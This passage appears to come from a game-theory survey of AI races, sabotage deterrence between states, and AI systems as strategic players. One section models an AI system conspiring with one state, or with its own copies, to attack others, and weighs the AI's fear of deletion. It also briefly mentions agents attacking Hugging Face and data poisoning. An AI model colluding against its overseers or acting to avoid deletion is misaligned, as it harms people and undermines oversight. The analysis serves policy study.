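The limitations listed in the RAND report suggest another way to change the game. RAND assumes that acceleration by one country is as dangerous as acceleration by both. Suppose instead that acceleration by one lowers each country's payoff by 10 and acceleration by both lowers it by 30. A country facing an accelerating rival then gets 34 by staying at the baseline pace and 30 by accelerating too. The game becomes chicken, which Abraham and colleagues thought implausible for AGI under their original assumptions. If the reductions are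 20 and 40, each country does better at the baseline pace whatever its rival does. How much a second racer adds to the danger therefore matters as much as the size of the danger.

### Returns along the way

Countries and companies also earn money before anyone reaches AGI. In a repeated version of the RAND game, each round passes without AGI with probability h, and players collect interim returns. Let C be the return to a country when both keep to the baseline pace, and F its return when it accelerates alone. If countries fix their pace in advance, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

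((1 − h)/h) × (gain from accelerating − c) < C − F.

Abraham and colleagues emphasize that patience can help sustain mutual restraint, since a high h gives interim returns more weight, but patience can also undermine it. When c = 20, mutual restraint was an equilibrium of the single game. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, mutual restraint stops being an equilibrium when accelerating alone earns just 0.45 more per round than restraint does. Companies that sell each new model presumably earn more by moving faster.

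Countries can do better if they respond to any breach of restraint by accelerating permanently, as the players did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma earlier. If AGI is likely to be far off, mutual restraint is stable as long as it earns more per round than mutual acceleration and each country notices when the other speeds up. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, adds risks that accumulate on the way to AGI and finds that they too could create conditions for cooperation.

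*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more companies moves them toward speed and raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a company that drops out leaves the race to its rivals and still shares in any disaster they cause.

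### Players who disagree about the danger

All the RAND results assume that both countries see the same risk. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the blog post mentioned earlier, gives a simple threshold that helps show what happens when they don't. Let winning be worth W, let doom cost D, and let d be the probability that the winner's AI causes doom. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. A lone builder expects (1 − d)W − dD, so it prefers to pause alongside its rival if

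d > W / (W + D).

According to the post, the threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad. The formula does not include how bad losing the race would be, so fear of a rival's victory cannot by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

That fear can still keep players from reaching the peaceful equilibrium. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, losing is as bad as winning is good, and d is 20 percent, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 44 percent likely to pause. If losing is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 62 percent.

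If one country estimates d at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent, the first has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and the second has those of an assurance game. If the second country knows the first's payoffs, both build, as in the mixed game of the first section, though both would have preferred a mutual pause.

The worried country could try to change its rival's mind by sharing evidence. But even a country that plans to race gains when its rival becomes more cautious, so warnings alone are not very credible. Test results that the rival can reproduce would be more persuasive.

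The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a lead for one of the two states, and each state has its own threshold for holding back. It assumes that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. In the model, a state that pauses is perfectly safe but slower.

A simplified version shows the main effect. Let a safe win be worth 1 and losing 0. A leader with a large lead wins 90 percent of the time if both states do the same thing, 80 percent if only the laggard races, and 95 percent if only the leader races. At parity each wins half the time, and a lone racer wins 70 percent of the time. The equilibria are:

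| Harm from a catastrophe, relative to the value of a safe win | Large lead | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both race |
| Twice as large | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both race, or both pause |
| Three times as large | Both pause | Both pause |

A state with a large lead will probably win anyway, so for it racing mostly adds risk. The state that is behind raises its chance of winning from 10 to 20 percent by racing, so it races unless a catastrophe would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. The game is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game, and a symmetric model cannot represent it.

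Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite open letters, expert statements and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. These are at best indirect evidence of how governments rank the outcomes. Also, a state that pauses in the model can still win the race, so its "pause" is closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium.

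### An experiment with an idealised race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race game for money. Each participant acted as a company competing with one other company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points and the player who chose Safe earned 0.6.

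The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum p of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. Because the setback never affected the loser, the experiment covers the risk that a company ruins itself but not the risk of a disaster that hurts everyone.

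Suppose each player must be either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. If both are safe, each expects 59 points. If both are unsafe, each expects 68(1 − p). If only one is unsafe, that player expects 121.6(1 − p) and the safe one expects 5.4. Both being safe is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − p), which requires p to be at least 0.515. Both being unsafe is an equilibrium if 68(1 − p) is at least 5.4, which requires p to be at most 0.921. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to be unsafe when p is below 0.515 and for both to be safe when p is above 0.921. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria.

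| Maximum risk (p) | Unsafe alone | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.6 | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At p = 0.1, the players are better off if both are unsafe than if both are safe. The versions with p = 0.6 and p = 0.9 are assurance games, in which a player should be safe if they think the other is likely enough to be safe. That probability must be above 68 percent at p = 0.6 and above 3 percent at p = 0.9. A prisoner's dilemma in these terms would need p between 0.132 and 0.515, so none of the three versions is one.

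Real participants could respond to each other, so Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the opponent's previous move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these strategies available, always being safe is never part of an equilibrium, because an opponent who is unsafe once and safe afterwards wins by half a step at little risk. When the risk level is 0.1 or 0.6, both players are unsafe throughout in every equilibrium. When it is 0.9, the only equilibrium is for both to start safe and copy each other, so neither is ever unsafe.

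| Maximum risk (p) | Unsafe choices in the four-strategy equilibrium | Unsafe choices by participants, from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 56% |

Of 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Their choices were far from equilibrium in all three versions, and raising the maximum risk from 0.6 to 0.9 made no detectable difference, contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypothesis. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices either.

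Part of the gap at 0.9 may come from the short list of strategies. Against someone who starts safe and then copies the other player, a player who is unsafe only in the fifth round expects about 61.3 points, compared with 59 for always staying safe. The peaceful equilibrium therefore disappears once players can choose when to be unsafe, and the equilibrium of the full game may involve some unsafe play. Still, people behaved the same way at 0.6 and 0.9, which is unlikely if they were choosing carefully.

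The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their opponents. The odds that a participant would be unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had been unsafe in the previous round. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind predicted more unsafe play only when both players had just been safe, and this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In a simpler version without interaction terms, the estimate had the opposite sign. All these analyses were exploratory.

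The difference in results between the lowest risk and the other two is also hard to interpret. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 0.1 version later, and 69 percent of its participants were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent at 0.6. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

They also fitted a model in which players gradually copy more successful strategies, much as in Nash's mass-action interpretation. In the version that fitted best, players responded so weakly to payoffs that they would switch to a strategy worth 50 points more with a probability of only 62 percent. So the experiment gives some support to the idea that unsafe conduct spreads by imitation, but little to predictions based on the equilibria.

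### What developers did in 2026

Real developers have more at stake than £2, and several changed course in 2026. Most of what they did is compatible with more than one game. Racing against a rival that races is a best response in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, so it does not show which game a company is in. Slowing down only when others do fits an assurance game, but slowing down alone, whatever others do, fits neither.

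In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026). The original pledge would have made sense if restraint were the best policy whatever others did. The new rule looks more like the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a state with a large lead pauses and states at parity may race. The rule is consistent with both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, because it leaves open whether Anthropic would race against rivals that had stopped.

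In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others. According to *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

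In an assurance game, one would expect an offer followed by a promise to match it. But these statements are weak evidence of such a game, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain from persuading its rivals to slow down. The promise about evaluators is stronger evidence because keeping it requires a sacrifice. It does not slow anyone down, but evaluators could provide the verification that Abraham and colleagues think cooperation requires.

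OpenAI's pauses are the hardest to fit into either game, because none of them depended on a rival doing the same. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company described halting part of its training for two weeks in August, after its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. It also delayed its largest planned training run until late that month. In September it paused training of its latest models again, and Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that it had decided not to release a model planned for October.

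If racing were a dominant strategy for OpenAI, it would not have stopped. In an assurance game it would have stopped only if it expected others to stop too, and there is no sign that it expected this. A game in which the company itself bears much of the risk fits better, as in the experiment when p is above 0.921 and safety is best whatever the rival does. Agents that break into other companies' systems immediately expose their developer to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. OpenAI may also have thought that it would lose little of its position in a few weeks. A company willing to spend two weeks repairing a dangerous system might still refuse to stop for two years to let the rest of the world catch up on safety.

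Meta has acted similarly. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company has enough reason to be careful without coordination. That is plausible for harms that fall on the developer, but much less so for harms that fall mainly on others.

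At the end of September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Signing is not yet evidence of restraint. Whether the companies keep the accord will be more informative, because it could be self-enforcing in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Even if they do keep it, they could continue racing, since it does not limit the speed of development.

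## Modelling deterrence between states and adding AI systems as further players

A country that fears losing the AI race can also try to stop its rival. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang based a strategy on this possibility in their March 2025 report, *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if a state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, its rivals will sabotage the project by disrupting its training runs or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. States foresee this, so none makes the attempt. According to TIME's essay *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the United States, China and Russia would all react this way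 to a rival close to gaining sole control.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a claim about equilibrium. It holds if rivals' best response to a state's bid for dominance is to sabotage the bid, and if the state's best response to rivals that would do so is not to bid. Sabotage can be the rivals' best response even when the prospect of it doesn't deter the state.

### A two-step game of sabotage

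Suppose one state, the bidder, decides whether to bid for dominance. Its rival sees the decision and then chooses whether to sabotage the bid. Sabotage works with probability q, and the bidder retaliates either way. If the bid succeeds, the bidder gains G and the rival loses L. If sabotage stops the bid, the bidder loses D. Retaliation inflicts a loss of K on the rival.

| | Bidder's payoff | Rival's payoff |
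|---|---|---|
| No bid | 0 | 0 |
| Bid, no sabotage | G | −L |
| Bid, sabotage | (1 − q)G − qD | −(1 − q)L − K |

Sabotage is credible if the rival would actually want to carry it out, which requires

qL > K.

It deters only if the bidder would then expect a loss, which requires

q > G / (G + D).

Let q be 0.3, L 100, K 20, and both G and D 50. Sabotage averts an expected loss of 30 at a cost of 20, so the threat is credible. But the bidder still expects 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 50 = 20 from bidding, compared with 0 from holding back. It bids, the rival attacks, and deterrence has failed even though nobody was bluffing. Only the chance of success varies in the next table:

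| Chance that sabotage works | What happens | Bidder | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Bid, no sabotage | 50 | −100 |
| 0.3 | Bid, sabotage | 20 | −90 |
| 0.6 | No bid | 0 | 0 |

Between 0.2 and 0.5, sabotage is good enough to be worth trying and too unreliable to prevent the bid.

A bigger prize widens this range. Katzke and Futerman argue that the belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage makes racing attractive and also makes war between great powers more likely. In the game, such an advantage raises both G and L. If both rise to 200, sabotage is credible once q is above 0.1, but it deters only if q is above 0.8.

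A threat can also support a Nash equilibrium without being credible. Suppose q is 0.1 and a sabotaged bidder would lose 500. A bidder sure of sabotage would expect 45 − 50 = −5 and would not bid, so "no bid" and "sabotage any bid" are best responses to each other. But if a bid were made, sabotage would cost the rival 20 and avert an expected loss of only 10, so the rival would not carry out the threat. Selten's subgame perfection, introduced in the first section, rules this equilibrium out.

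The same test applies to the retaliation. If striking back would only hurt the bidder further, the rival may not expect it, and K falls. A lower K makes sabotage more credible but does not help it deter, because K does not appear in the second condition.

### How likely sabotage is to work

The best-known critique of MAIM is a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr restates it in a later RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

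The proponents have already given part of an answer. Besides bombing, they consider milder measures, such as covert operations to spoil a training run, which would not require an attack on every data centre. They also argue that sabotage is relatively easy and that no great power would stand by while a rival gained a monopoly. In the game, these claims mean that q is reasonably high and L is enormous.

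Some evidence suggests that data centres are exposed to attack. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) describes a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory in which two nations each build AI resources and can degrade the other's. The largest American sites have known addresses and conspicuous power needs. One in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, draws an estimated 751 megawatts. The researchers also mention poisoning training data as an easier method, because the number of poisoned examples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant however large the training set is.

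In March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages. Iran later threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates but did not strike it. The attacks are good evidence that drones can disrupt cloud services within their range, but much weaker evidence that anyone could stop a well-defended project in the middle of the United States or China, especially one that could move its work elsewhere.

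Jacob Stokes, a former American national security official, has considered what the United States might do if China were about to reach AGI first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", while missiles and bombs would be the most dangerous option. Averaging the chances of success across these options hides a problem for MAIM. Suppose a cyberattack works 30 percent of the time and brings a loss of 5 from retaliation, while a missile strike works 70 percent of the time and brings a loss of 80. With the other numbers from the first example, the cyberattack is credible but doesn't deter. The missile strike would deter, but it isn't credible because the loss of 80 from retaliation exceeds the loss of 70 that the strike averts.

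### Fast bids, false alarms and hair triggers

A state might also finish building superintelligence before its rival can act. Mazarr argues that the state could then use the superintelligence to block the attack. If sabotage that comes in time has a 60 percent chance of working, but the state has a 20 percent chance of finishing first, sabotage has a 48 percent chance of stopping the bid overall, just below the 50 percent needed to deter it.

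The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further, arguing that the advantage of being first eliminates deterrence because each side will launch an unfinished, unsafe system before the other can. But haste also lowers the value of bidding. If a rushed system that escaped sabotage had a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster worth −200 to the bidder, the bid in this example would no longer be worthwhile. The argument therefore depends on the bidder either ignoring the danger or expecting its rival to launch soon anyway. The second case is the race game of the previous section.

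*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that an American superintelligence project would be no better for China if the United States lost control of the system, since a misaligned superintelligence could disempower both countries. A rival therefore still has reason to sabotage a project whose builder would lose control of the system, even though the builder no longer has reason to pursue it.

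MAIM also requires the rival to recognize a bid. Mazarr objects that progress toward superintelligence has no obvious threshold and that intelligence reports on it would be too unreliable to justify starting a war. An extension of the game shows how much reliable detection matters. In it, sabotage works 70 percent of the time, which would easily deter a bid if the rival saw everything. The rival instead relies on an alarm that sounds in 90 percent of cases when a state bids and in 10 percent when it doesn't. A successful attack on a state that was not bidding also lowers that state's payoff by 50.

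Perfect deterrence is not an equilibrium. If no state ever bid, every alarm would be false, and a rival that knew this would ignore alarms, which would make bidding safe. In one equilibrium, the state bids about 4 percent of the time and the rival attacks after 84 percent of alarms. The rival is indifferent between attacking and holding back because two alarms in seven are genuine. Five attacks in seven therefore hit a state that was not bidding.

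In a worse equilibrium, the rival attacks whether or not an alarm sounds. The state then expects −20 if it bids and −35 if it holds back, because it will suffer the attack either way and bidding at least gives it a chance of winning. So it bids, which justifies the attack. This is close to the "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" that the RAND authors feared.

Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, neither side could gain from a first strike, because the other would still have had the weapons to strike back. Under MAIM, states threaten a first strike in response to a rival's research.

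Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, prefers another idea from that period, Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose each side would lose 300 in a war. The rival won't start one deliberately to avert a loss of 100. But it might take a step with a 20 percent risk of accidental war, an expected loss of 60, if it expects the bidder to back down afterwards. If persisting would expose the bidder to a further 20 percent risk, its expected payoff from doing so is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 300 = −20, so it backs down. Such threats can be credible when threats of deliberate attack are not, but they work only by creating a risk of a war that neither side wants.

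### Surviving a rival's success instead

The main alternative from RAND is to make a rival's progress less frightening. Mazarr proposes mutual promises not to attack AI projects, better intelligence, continued investment, and above all resilience, which includes dispersing data centres and protecting critical infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a similar strategy designed neither to win the race nor to slow it.

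In the two-step game, resilience does not always help. If the bidder's data centres become harder to attack and q falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the bidder goes from not bidding to making a bid that the rival sabotages. If q falls to 0.1, the bid goes ahead and the rival no longer attacks. Resilience on the rival's side instead reduces L. With L at 30, the rival attacks only if q is above two thirds. Taken far enough, either measure prevents a war over the project but lets the project continue.

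The dispute is largely about what a successful bid would do. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one country a monopoly. If he is right, G and L are both modest, and threatening war to avert a modest loss makes little sense. But if one project could disarm the rest of the world, resilience would be a poor substitute for stopping it.

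Evidence about China's present views gives Mazarr some support. CNAS (2026), the Washington research institute that published Stokes's report, describes AGI as a rising priority for Beijing, but not the overriding goal it is in Silicon Valley. Mazarr also notes that Chinese experts don't seem to expect a sudden strategic defeat. He accepts that a clear breakthrough could change how China now ranks the outcomes.

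### Root's sequence of games

MAIM treats sabotage as a threat that states will rarely have to carry out, whereas in Philip Root's paper for RAND both sides carry it out. Root starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant policy, so the only equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other.

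Root then adds complications one at a time. In this illustration, which doesn't use Root's own payoffs, each side gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both sabotage. If only one side sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Root adds decisive "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, and finds that they strengthen the incentive to compete. Suppose they raise the lone saboteur's payoff to 6 and lower the victim's to −3. Sabotage was already dominant, but restraint is now harder to restore by other means, such as repetition. If the game repeats and the victim can always retaliate, the discount factor β needed to sustain restraint rises from one third to 0.6.

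In Root's model, repeating the game makes competition worse, though the folk theorem might suggest that it would help. This could happen if an early success lasts. Suppose that after a surprise attack the victim can retaliate in later rounds only with probability v, and that otherwise the attacker keeps getting 6 each round. When v is 0.8, restraint requires a discount factor β of at least 0.75. When v is 0.6 or less, no degree of patience is enough.

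Root finds that pre-emptive strikes add further instability. In the illustration, the option of destroying the victim's means of retaliation lowers v, possibly to zero.

**Shared risks.** Finally, Root includes existential and systemic dangers, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, that accumulate over time. These could create conditions for cooperation. Suppose every round without mutual restraint has a probability h of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing from then on. Even if the victim can never retaliate, permanent dominance is then worth

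6 / (1 − β(1 − h)),

while permanent mutual restraint is worth 3 / (1 − β). At β = 0.95, restraint is better once h exceeds 5.3 percent per round. At β = 0.99, a risk of about 1 percent is enough, because a more patient country has more to lose from a catastrophe.

That makes the game an assurance game, in which mutual restraint and mutual sabotage are both equilibria. If the other side is going to sabotage, restraint does not remove the risk, and sabotage is still the best response. Restraint would be best whatever the other side did only if a second aggressor added a good deal of danger. Similarly, in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, pausing is best whatever the other developer does when a losing developer's AI can also cause disaster.

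The sequence shows that the same type of model can produce both pessimism about sabotage and hope for cooperation. The hope depends on both governments believing in the shared risk, a belief that the prisoner's dilemma at the start does not require.

### When players can deviate together

In all these games the AI system is something that states build and attack. Once it has goals and moves of its own, it becomes a third player. Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so two of the three players may still be able to gain at the third's expense by changing strategy together. This problem is easy to miss in two-player examples.

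Robert Aumann proposed a stricter concept, strong equilibrium, in 1959. A combination of strategies is a strong equilibrium if no group of players, of any size, can all gain by changing their strategies together while the other players keep theirs. This condition is often too strict for any combination to meet. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, has no strong equilibrium, because both players would gain by moving together from mutual attack to mutual restraint.

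Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed coalition-proof equilibrium in 1987 for players who can talk but cannot make binding agreements. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group of players can gain by a self-enforcing joint deviation, meaning one from which no smaller group of the deviators would gain by a further self-enforcing change. Mutual attack is coalition-proof in the prisoner's dilemma, because two players who agreed on restraint would each gain by attacking. It is not coalition-proof in the assurance game, where both players would prefer to keep an agreement on restraint.

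Suppose now that states A and B and an AI system each choose between restraint and attack:

| Who attacks | State A | State B | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Only B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Only the AI | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A and the AI | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| B and the AI | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Restraint by all three players is a Nash equilibrium, because attacking alone would reduce either state's payoff from 3 to 2 and the AI system's from 3 to 0. But if A and the AI system attack together while B shows restraint, A gets 5 and the AI system gets 4, so restraint by all three is not a strong equilibrium. It is not coalition-proof either, because neither attacker would gain by backing out alone. A's payoff would fall to 2 if it did, and the AI system's would fall to 3.

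War among all three is also a Nash equilibrium. It is not a strong equilibrium, because all three would gain from peace, but it is the only coalition-proof equilibrium in pure strategies. In any group that agreed to stop fighting, some member would gain by breaking the agreement, alone or with a partner. Coalition-proofness therefore selects the worst of the Nash equilibria in this game, and an analyst who checked only solo deviations would miss this.

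These concepts also have a weakness, because they hold B's strategy fixed while the others conspire. Suppose that, with probability z, B notices the plot in time to attack as well, which leaves everyone with a payoff of 1. State A still gains from joining the plot if z is below one half, but the AI system gains only if z is below one third. The plot needs both of them, so better monitoring can protect the peace even if it would miss more than half of all plots.

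Distrust between the conspirators also protects B. If the AI system thinks the probability that A will delete it after the victory is above one quarter, and that it would then get nothing, its expected payoff from the plot falls below 3 and it prefers peace. State A may also worry that the AI system will betray it. This protection would weaken if promises between people and AI systems became more believable, for example through the long record of honoured contracts that Salib and Goldstein hope for. Courts would not enforce an agreement to overthrow a rival, but a reputation for keeping promises would still make a partner more attractive for such a plot.

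AI systems could also conspire without a state. In the earlier example, two copies of an AI system gain only by attacking together, so mutual waiting is a Nash equilibrium but not a coalition-proof one. Copies running in the data centres of two rival countries could be in this position, and each government might be watching the other more closely than its own AI system.

### AI systems that are faithful to rival groups

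If each government's AI system ranks outcomes exactly as that government does, the two states are still the only players. If they were in a prisoner's dilemma before the AI systems were added, they remain in one, and a faithful AI adviser would tell each state to attack.

Faithful systems can still change the payoffs. A system that made cyberattacks more reliable would raise q in the sabotage game, which could move two states from peace into open conflict or from conflict into deterrence. Faithful systems could also help states make conditional commitments, as in program equilibrium, if each government could verify that the other side's program controls its forces.

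Conflicts inside a country also carry over. If AI remains a tool, α in Mohseni's bargaining model measures how much the people who control the AI care about everyone else. An AI system can be perfectly aligned with those people and still leave the rest of the population worse off than before.

### Which people keep their leverage

Even if the AI system does have its own goals, people will not be equally able to bargain with it. Mohseni computes an example in which an elite of 5 percent controls something the AI system depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. The elite has more bargaining power than the remaining 95 percent and loses only 20 percent of its pre-AI payoff if bargaining fails, compared with 80 percent for the others. The table gives the care for humans (α) that each group needs from the system to stay as well off as before AI:

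| Independence of the AI system (θ) | Elite | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.96 |

The elite needs no care until the system is 92 percent independent. Averaging hides this, since the population as a whole needs an α of 0.73 at θ = 0.5. Mohseni also reports that if the majority has the same bargaining power and cost of conflict as the elite, it needs no care at θ = 0.5 either. The whole gap at that point therefore comes from assuming that the two groups differ in these respects. The differences are plausible, because ordinary workers can replace one another and the owner of a unique factory has no substitute, but the model doesn't derive their sizes.

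As an earlier section explained, suppliers that compete to sell the AI system the same input end up no better off than they would be without a deal. They could all expect to gain by forming a cartel and asking for more, so the competitive outcome is not a strong equilibrium. But each supplier would then want to undercut the others, so the cartel is not self-enforcing, and the competitive outcome can still be coalition-proof. Countries that hoped to keep leverage over AI through their control of chips would need a treaty with penalties, or joint ownership, to hold such a cartel together.

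### Competition among AI systems

Mohseni finds that when several AI systems compete for human partners, as employers compete for workers, the human share rises to at most 1 − θ, where the winning system gains nothing from the partnership. In the earlier example with θ = 0.8, competition could double the human share from 0.1 to 0.2, which would leave humans with 87 percent of their pre-AI payoff. More competitors would not raise the share further, because they can only bid up to what human help is worth. Copies of one model, or systems from one developer, might not compete at all.

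Mohseni argues that it isn't enough for one of several powerful AI systems to care about humans, because care for humans is a public good among AI systems that value human welfare. Each benefits when another provides it, so each would rather keep its own resources and let the others give. In equilibrium, a system gives something only if every system that cares more has already given all it has.

In a small example, two AI systems start with one unit of resources each and a capability of 10, and human productivity is 4, as before. One system has an α of 0.95 and the other 0.5. The first gives humans everything it produces, which is half of total output, and the second gives nothing, so only the second can reinvest. If each unit it keeps adds another unit of resources, the human share in successive rounds is 0.50, 0.40, 0.32, 0.26 and 0.22. By the fifth round, the share is below the 0.25 that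 humans need to be as well off as before AI.

Mohseni proves that this decline happens whenever AI systems grow in proportion to what they keep and at least one system with resources cares too little. With human productivity at 4, that means an α of at most 0.87 when capability is 10 and at most 0.985 when it is 100. If all the systems care equally, there is an equilibrium in which they give in proportion to their resources and the human share stays constant.

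The result assumes that each system considers only the current round when it decides how much to give. A system that cared about humans and planned ahead would probably keep enough to avoid falling behind its rival, just as a charitable foundation invests its endowment so it can give more later. It might also help humans penalize the less caring system. So the proof is a convincing argument that one generous AI system is not enough, but it is less convincing if that system is also strategic.

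## Checking whether people and AI systems reach equilibrium

The equilibria in earlier sections came from comparing cells in small tables or solving short formulas. Real players could reach an equilibrium by calculating it, by learning from experience, or through selection, in which AI systems that play well spread and the others disappear. None of these routes always works, and experiments with people and language models give mixed results.

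### Calculating an equilibrium

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his proof gives no quick way to find one. For two-player games, a simple method is to guess which pure strategies each player uses, then solve for the probabilities that make each player indifferent among their own. In almost all such games, both players use the same number of strategies at equilibrium, so a game with two strategies each has five cases to check, consisting of four pairs of pure strategies and one case in which both players mix. With 10 strategies each there are 184,755 cases, and with 50 each there are about 10²⁹.

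Better methods exist, but nobody knows one that is fast for every game. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou gave a reason in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), where they proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it can be hard to find. Solving one is like looking for the end of a corridor in a huge network of one-way corridors that never branch or merge. Someone standing at the start of a corridor knows that it ends somewhere, because the network is finite, but walking to the end might take an astronomical number of steps.

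"Complete" means that any problem in the class can be converted into a search for a Nash equilibrium. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore solve every problem in the class quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has ruled it out. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng showed that the problem is this hard even with two players.

The computer scientist Kamal Jain drew the lesson for economists that if your laptop can't find the equilibrium, the market can't either. But the result that equilibria are hard to find is about the worst cases. They are easy to find in small games, where there is little to check, in games of any size with dominant strategies, and in two-player games where one side's gain is always the other's loss. A proposed equilibrium of a two-player game is also easy to check, by working out whether either player would gain by switching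 to another pure strategy.

Most published models of humans and AI give each side two or three moves, so the difficulty of computing an equilibrium does not cast doubt on their arithmetic. It does give reason to doubt that the players would find the equilibrium of the much larger game they are really in. A player who faces 20 yes-or-no decisions in a row has more than a million complete plans, and each further decision doubles the number, so greater computing power would help an AI system less than one might expect.

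### Learning can go round in circles

In Nash's mass-action interpretation, players learn from experience instead of calculating the equilibrium, but their play may never stabilize. Suppose two people play matching pennies, where Row wins if the coins match and Column wins if they differ. Each player shows the side that would have won the previous round. They start with two heads, so Row wins. Column switches to tails and wins, Row switches to tails and wins, Column switches back to heads and wins, and Row switches back to heads, so after four rounds the cycle repeats. Each shows heads half the time, as in the equilibrium, but a player who noticed the pattern could win every round.

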